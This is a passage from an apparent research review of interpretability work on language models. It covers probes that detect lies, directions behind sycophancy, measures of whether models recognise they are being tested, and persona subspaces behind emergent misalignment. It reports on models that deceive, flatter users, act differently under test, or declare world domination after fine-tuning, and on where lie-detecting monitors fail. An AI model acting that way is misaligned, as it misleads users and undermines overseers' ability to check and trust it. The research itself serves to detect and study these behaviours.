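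A general direction may therefore exist even when a probe fails to transfer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. In one domain it is (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, −3) for false ones. In another, the first coordinate is still 1 for true and −1 for false, but the second varies by tens for reasons unrelated to truth. A probe that uses the difference in means from the first domain points along (1, 3). In the second domain, the irrelevant coordinate dominates the probe's output, so the probe does little better than chance. The direction (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly in both domains, but training only on the first gives no reason to prefer it, because (1, 3) works equally well there.

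A probe can succeed on every domain even if the domains share nothing, because it can combine separate directions, as in the earlier example where an averaged direction detected two unrelated subgroups. In a similar result from Azizian and colleagues, a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the specialised probes and about as well as their sum. They took this as evidence that the directions were perpendicular. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

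The general probe cannot rely on a direction that represents only literal truth, because it has to classify true statements as honest in most domains but as lies when the user expects falsehoods.

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of differing generality by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations and training again. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked well across the domains. After they also removed directions that only some domains shared, new probes still worked on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others. In a separate experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own domain, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. The domains therefore seem to overlap in several combinations,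 which is more complicated than one shared core with an addition for each context.

### Comparing directions by what varies

Azizian and colleagues relied partly on the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions alike. But activations vary greatly along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. They therefore compare two probes u and v with a weighted version, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

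weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data.

The probes u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, then uᵀΣv is 100 − 1 = 99. Both uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are 100 + 1 = 101, so the weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The probes give the second coordinate opposite signs, but it varies so little that their scores are almost the same.

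Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, even for pairs such as definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached an AUROC of 0.99.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, then

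AUROC = Φ(s/√2), weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the cosine compares the probe with the best one for the target domain. An s of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and an s of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. The two quantities level off in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. In three models and 24 datasets, including some unrelated to truth, R² stayed above 0.93, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

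The weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the target domain, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a probe will miss a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of. It also does not cast doubt on the failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly. But it shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate representations.

Training also affects how much the domains overlap. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes for four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59, so the later training had made the models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic,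 though the comparison does not show that it causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

### Probes that measure something else

A probe can also transfer perfectly without detecting lying. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two topics. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie followed the same role-play template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have recognised the template rather than lying. A later experiment trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. Something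 seems to carry over between the two kinds of lie, but less than the perfect scores suggested.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which the prompts for honest and deceptive answers are almost identical. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on allies could be tracking either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

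Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that was trained to lie to rivals and always did. At the last layer, probes trained on allies scored 0.006 for the truth on rivals. This is equivalent to scoring 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the true bit outright, so their score shows only that the truth was still readable.

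Retraining a probe for each context can also create an apparent difference between contexts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu fitted one probe on a particular prompt and another on a reference prompt, then tested both on the first prompt. Both classified every ally example correctly, but on rival examples the first probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most probes worked well when the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the character's. But a probe could succeed there by recognising the prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers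 after the character's prompt. In another test, the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for five probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
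| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New mixture of examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on statements, negated statements and questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Those questions separate truth from obedience, so the perfect formatting score is unsurprising. The role-play results are more informative because a single linear direction worked where others had failed, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the training examples. There may be further confusions that nobody has identified. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones,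 but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Lies with and without instructions

Researchers train many deception probes on facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. A probe trained with generic instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797. They conclude that developers should match probes to the type of deception they are worried about. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose the best instructions for each set after seeing the results. They also did not train one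 probe on all the deception sets together, so their result is compatible with the general probe that Ying and colleagues found.

In practice, the lies that matter most are the ones a model tells without being instructed to, and models differ greatly in how often they tell them. In one setting of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time when it only had an incentive to lie and 88% of the time when instructed to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied 53% of the time with only an incentive and 86% of the time when instructed.

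*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lying in Llama-3.1-70B. The directions for the two had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Luikham treats this as evidence of a shared component, whereas Azizian and colleagues had described cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. But probes trained to distinguish kinds of instructed lie correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Spontaneous and instructed lying seem to share a general signal of deception, but overlap much less in what distinguishes one kind of lie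 from another.

Some lies depend entirely on what the model knows. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built persona directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the two. They built a separate knowledge direction by contrasting questions that a model could answer with questions that nobody could, adding the same denial after each question.

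They then tested both on 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama-3.3-70B that all used exactly that sentence. The three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. The knowledge direction scored 0.793. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on a small sample from Gemma. Across five sets of lies from Llama, however, a persona direction did better, averaging an AUROC of 0.899 against the knowledge direction's 0.825. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so topic may have contributed to the knowledge direction's advantage.

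### Detecting a lie and causing one

A direction that detects falsehood well does not necessarily influence whether the model tells the truth. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test favoured the domain-specific directions because most of them came from factual statements, while the general one also reflected sycophantic lying.

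A gap between detecting and causing can arise even when there is only one mechanism. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d,

where d is the difference in means, Σ is now the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the earlier example of an activation (s + n, n), the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1) if the noise n has a variance of 1. A tiny λ gives the probe's direction, (1, −1), and a very large one gives nearly (1, 0), the difference in means.

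Sadeghi and Becker tested such directions in three models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that was the best detector shifted a model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means, which was a worse detector. For positive and negative sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. So a direction that detects lies well but steers badly is not evidence that lying has another cause. This does not fully explain the steering results of Ying and colleagues, because they found both their general and specific directions with the same kind of probe.

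The best place to detect a lie can also differ from the best place to find a steering direction. Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that token, a probe for spontaneous lies scored only 0.604. On the spontaneous prompts, directions from instructed lies raised fabrication from 6 to 85 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for directions from spontaneous lies. Yet probes trained on spontaneous lies had transferred better than those trained on instructed lies.

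Some directions that detect lies almost perfectly have little useful effect when added to or subtracted from a model's activations. In Nyoma's experiments, adding the deception direction produced no plausible lies on eight questions, and subtracting it didn't restore any of eight true answers. Jayabahu took the direction that identified the secret bit perfectly and added it to the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

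## Do sycophancy and awareness of being tested each have a single source?

Giving several behaviours the same name is no evidence that they share a mechanism. People use "sycophancy" both for a chatbot that accepts a user's wrong sum and for one that calls a dull poem brilliant. "Evaluation awareness" means a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it by asking models to pick out test transcripts, by searching the models' written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", and by training probes on the models' activations.

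### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated three behaviours that can be mixed together in a single sycophancy score. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model repeats it, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

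A model that repeats a user's wrong answer may not know the right one. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise.

They then computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference in means. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), though they moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

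Steering along each direction mostly changed only the behaviour that direction came from. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, followed by the largest change in another behaviour, both in percentage points.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
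| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The effects were less selective in more natural settings. One test used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, without checking what the model knew. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For the genuine-agreement direction, the corresponding ratio was 2.9. In another test, users pressed a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But steering in the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither test included natural flattery, so the evidence on praise comes mainly from compliments the researchers had inserted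 into replies.

### Two kinds of agreement, or two shared signals?

These results are hard to reconcile with a single agreement feature that is sometimes too strong. But they don't show that models use separate mechanisms to agree with true claims and false ones. Suppose that on every prompt the later layers carry one signal, *a*, for agreeing with the user and another, *c*, for giving the correct answer.

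| Reply | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Correct disagreement | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 0 |

If all four kinds of reply are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement is (1, 0) minus the average of the other three rows, or (0.67, −0.67). For genuine agreement it is (0.67, 0.67), so the cosine between the two directions is 0. In early layers that carry only *a*, both directions would be (0.67, 0), with a cosine of 1. The directions would therefore diverge as soon as the model computed which answer was correct.

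These two signals would also explain the selective steering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raises *a* and lowers *c*. If the user's claim is false, both changes favour the wrong answer. If the claim is true, the user's answer is also the correct one, so the changes cancel and genuine agreement stays the same. The two signals would not explain praise, because neither would make a model flatter anyone.

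In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic. The model agreed both with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs, but it agreed only with the correct side about the shape of the Earth. Buchan then steered the model with a vector for the difference between disagreement and agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but by only 14% on established facts, where it had started just as high. This is what one would expect if steering mainly lowers *a*, because *c* still supports agreement that the Earth is round. However, the vector was not specific to sycophancy, since it also made the model less willing to affirm that vaccines do not cause autism.

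### Facts, opinions and social pressure

Different kinds of sycophantic agreement seem to share a direction in some models but not in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

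| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering gave the same result. In Gemma, the vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, while the fact vector changed it by 19. Using both vectors, each at its own strength, reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7% without ruining the replies. A single vector made from both kinds of example reduced it to 14%.

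Baez and colleagues therefore found something close to a single cause in Gemma and largely separate causes in Llama. The contrast is somewhat uncertain because Llama's fact vector was weak even on facts, which they suggest may be due to accidental features of the data.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found what looks like a core shared by three kinds of sycophancy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes distinguished the three motives perfectly, but each motive had its own system prompt, and the probes could have been detecting that. More informatively, the activations for the three motives shared a dominant direction and differed mainly along directions with less variation. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for warm agreement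 than for the other motives, but none was specific to seeking approval or avoiding conflict.

Most of these directions come from activations recorded after the model has written its reply, so they may partly describe what the model has already said. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction in activations recorded just before the model replied to a user's pushback. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference in means separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm with an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but only 0.53 on questions left out. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a strong direction when there was one.

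The two models also differed in which kind of pressure affected them more. Qwen switched to a wrong answer 50% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 38% of the time when the user was upset. Llama switched 38% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 52% when the user was upset. These are very small models, and the result does not rule out a nonlinear signal or one in particular attention heads.

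### The case for a single sycophancy direction

Researchers have nevertheless controlled sycophancy with a single vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors. An automated procedure builds each vector from a description of a trait by generating contrasting replies. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), researchers can use these vectors to monitor sycophancy and to change how much of it a model shows.

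Vennemeyer and colleagues accept this and attribute it to averaging. A difference in means computed from mixed examples still overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so one vector can control several behaviours that have separate causes.

Different vectors can also have similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues steered models with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had made without any data on sycophancy. On average, these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although their cosine similarities to that vector were below 0.17. Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Kelkar and colleagues note that low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that the vectors act through different mechanisms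 in later layers. For refusal, Cheng and colleagues found that dissimilar vectors worked through largely the same components.

To be useful for monitoring, the vector has to work on kinds of sycophancy that its makers did not include. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters in small Llama models. Probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The results also favour persona vectors as a starting point for detectors that have to work across contexts, so a general vector may be a good basis for a monitor. However, a good score on one cluster is weak evidence that the monitor will work on the other.

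A single score can also hide opposite effects. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic chatbots seem to people, with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The overall score was unrelated to how much people trusted the chatbot, but people trusted chatbots less when they found them obsequious and more when they found them excited. These findings are about how people respond to chatbots, so they don't show that a model produces obsequiousness and excitement by different mechanisms.

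Finer labels can also separate behaviours that belong together. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which Vennemeyer also led, treats open praise and subtler validation as one tendency to flatter and affirm users, expressed more or less explicitly. If both also come from one mechanism, steering with a direction found on open praise should change subtler validation too.

### Six measures of evaluation awareness

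In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models from seven families to see whether different measures of evaluation awareness agree. In one task, the models had to say whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Another measure was how well a probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Another was how much a model's compliance with harmful requests varied when the prompt described the situation as real, hypothetical or graded.

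Nayan and colleagues correlated every pair of six measures across the models, and only 1 of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (−0.79), and this held after the researchers controlled for model size. Recognising transcripts was almost unrelated to the probe's score (−0.11) and to a version of the task that controlled for prompt format (−0.18).

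They describe evaluation awareness as having at least three loosely linked axes: an internal signal, an ability to recognise tests that depends mostly on format, and how easily rewording disrupts that ability. But their conclusion lists sensitivity to the framing of harmful requests as the third axis instead. That choice is odd because sensitivity to framing is the only measure that correlated strongly with recognising tests.

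### Detecting a test or detecting its format

Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, so a probe can appear to detect tests when it actually detects multiple-choice options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. She then had another model rewrite users' requests in the format of a benchmark, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

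Training on examples of both contexts in both formats reduced the error to 7.2%. The new probe classified every casually worded test prompt as a test, whereas the original had classified none as tests. Devbunova concludes that probes can learn to recognise context if the training data separate it from format. But the casual test prompts were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and their text may contain nothing that marks them as tests. The probe may have learned to distinguish that dataset from real users' requests.

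This matters for the correlations because Nayan and colleagues used the same prompts for their format-controlled task. Most of the strong models did badly on it. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts. If the labels don't correspond to anything a model could recognise as a test, scores on the task cannot measure evaluation awareness, and it is unsurprising that they don't correlate.

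### What a weak correlation shows

A correlation across models shows whether models that score high on one measure also score high on another, which is different evidence from finding separate directions within one model. Two measures can depend on the same signal and still be uncorrelated across models. Suppose every model has a single internal signal *e* for being tested, and two measures equal *pe* and *qe*, where *p* and *q* are how strongly that model's signal affects each measure. If *e* is 1 in four models and (*p*, *q*) is (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), the measures are uncorrelated, yet doubling *e* would double both of them in every model. Conversely, two separate mechanisms would produce correlated scores if the same kind of training strengthened both.

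Noise weakens correlations further. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each measure's variation that are not noise. If the true correlation is 0.6 and half of the variation in each measure is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. With the 32 to 36 models in each comparison, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The models were not fully independent either, since some were the same Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched on or off.

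The 14 non-significant correlations are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They are better evidence for Nayan and colleagues' practical conclusion that a score on one of these tests cannot substitute for a score on another.

### Representing a test and mentioning it

Comparing measures within each model avoids the first of these problems. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator", so that format would not influence the direction. At the best layer, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

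They then checked whether a stronger reading on a prompt made the model more likely to mention being tested. Another language model rated these mentions from 0 to 3. The correlation between the readings and the ratings stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer. In four of the six models, it was no higher than the best result from random directions.

The measures could hardly have shown a strong relationship between representing a test and mentioning it, so this result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. At least 93.9% of each model's replies were rated 0. When only a share *s* of replies is rated above 0, and those ratings are nearly all the same, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(3*s*(1 − *s*)). That limit is about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often, in 6.1% of replies, and about 0.07 for the one that did so in 0.17% of replies. All the prompts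 also came from a single benchmark, so the readings probably varied less than they would have across tests and ordinary conversations.

When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the evaluation side of the direction, the average rating rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, even though its normal variation hardly predicts it. However, the direction came from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so adding it may just introduce the topic of evaluation.

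Nayan and colleagues also found that one direction affected several tasks within a single model when they added it at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering towards evaluation reduced the AUROC for recognising test transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and made the model label every ordinary prompt in a third task as a test. A random vector of the same strength did not reproduce these effects. But when they steered the other way, a random vector lowered the transcript AUROC to 0.608, almost as far as the real one (0.601). Some of the disruption to that task may therefore come from strong steering in general. The effects on the other tasks are better evidence of a shared cause, and they come from one of the model families in the sample that produced the weak correlations.

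One signal could affect both what a model writes about a test and how it behaves, without the writing causing the behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Evidence that mentioning a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and that in one study, adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another study, of open reasoning models, similar edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

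## Does one persona representation explain emergent misalignment?

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow task produces several different kinds of bad behaviour together. This differs from sycophancy and evaluation awareness, which are each a single name for behaviours that may have little in common inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

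Emergent misalignment is perhaps the strongest case in this report for a single-cause account. It would be odd if fine-tuning on code altered dozens of unrelated mechanisms separately. But fine-tuning adjusts a great many weights at once, so one cause in the training data could still produce several causes inside the model.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference seemed to come from what the examples implied about their author. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. The inference account is a single-cause account, in which the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is writing and uses one representation of the author in every domain. In the accumulation account, training happens to alter some directions that also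 govern unrelated behaviour, and the broad misalignment is a by-product.

Later results weaken the evidence from the security-course control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational version does become misaligned, but only when test prompts contain cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. In Nadaf's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational code, but only 1.8–5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the insecure code. The educational framing may therefore do more to limit where misalignment appears than to prevent it.

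### Toxic and sarcastic characters

A persona is a consistent character that a model's replies express. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the latents that best controlled emergent misalignment. They call the strongest of their final ten the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models, whether they had learned from bad code or bad advice.

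Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning examples more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits.

Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm or satire. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The ten latents' directions were more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not identical. This looks more like several representations with a common component than one persona.

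Soligo and colleagues (2025) found something similar without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned replies. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. But the same method also gave separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, and some of the small weight changes in one fine-tuned model seemed to specialise in different kinds. So finding an effective general direction doesn't rule out a richer representation.

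Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for persona features in four open models. For each training domain, they listed the 200 features whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. They selected 126 candidates across the four models, mainly by their descriptions, and 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering the most effective one, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

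Most of the other changes were probably incidental, since features drawn at random from the same lists almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature rose didn't predict its effect either. The features that did cause misalignment caused different kinds. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid rules about gender and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. Weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also didn't consistently suppress it in fine-tuned models. Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's claims about its role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

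A rise in a persona feature's activation is not always enough to change behaviour. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web documents that most activated 23 features. Activation rose for 21 of the features, but human-written documents did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, even when reformatted as replies to prompts. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did cause it, at rates of up to about 10%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although they detected no misalignment at that level. The feature's activation may have to pass a threshold, or misalignment may also require other changes. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, which training on web text in its original form would not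 do.

### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Researchers chose most of these features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. Generate a reply under a neutral prompt.
2. Have the model read that reply twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful.
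3. Subtract the activations from the two readings and average over the reply's tokens.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of prompts in the same domain, and find the four perpendicular directions that best capture the differences.

The two readings contain the same words, unlike the contrasting replies used to compute persona vectors, so the difference between them reflects the model's representation of who is speaking.

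Nadaf did this for four domains, including code and sports, and measured the overlap between the resulting subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About half of one domain's persona subspace therefore lay inside another's, which suggests a large shared core and some domain-specific parts. Most of the shared core (82%) lay outside a similar core for writing style.

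Nadaf tested whether misalignment depends on this subspace by removing it from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, and compared each intervention with a control.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% misaligned falls to 0.0% | Random subspace: 27.5% |
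| Add to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | Random vector: no misalignment |
| Remove from activations after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Random subspace: no reduction |
| Remove from weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | Ordinary updates: 26.7% |

The first two results are unusually strong evidence for a single-cause account. With the subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers on any of 83 groups of test prompts. When Nadaf added it in increasing amounts, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. The subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still prevented all misalignment.

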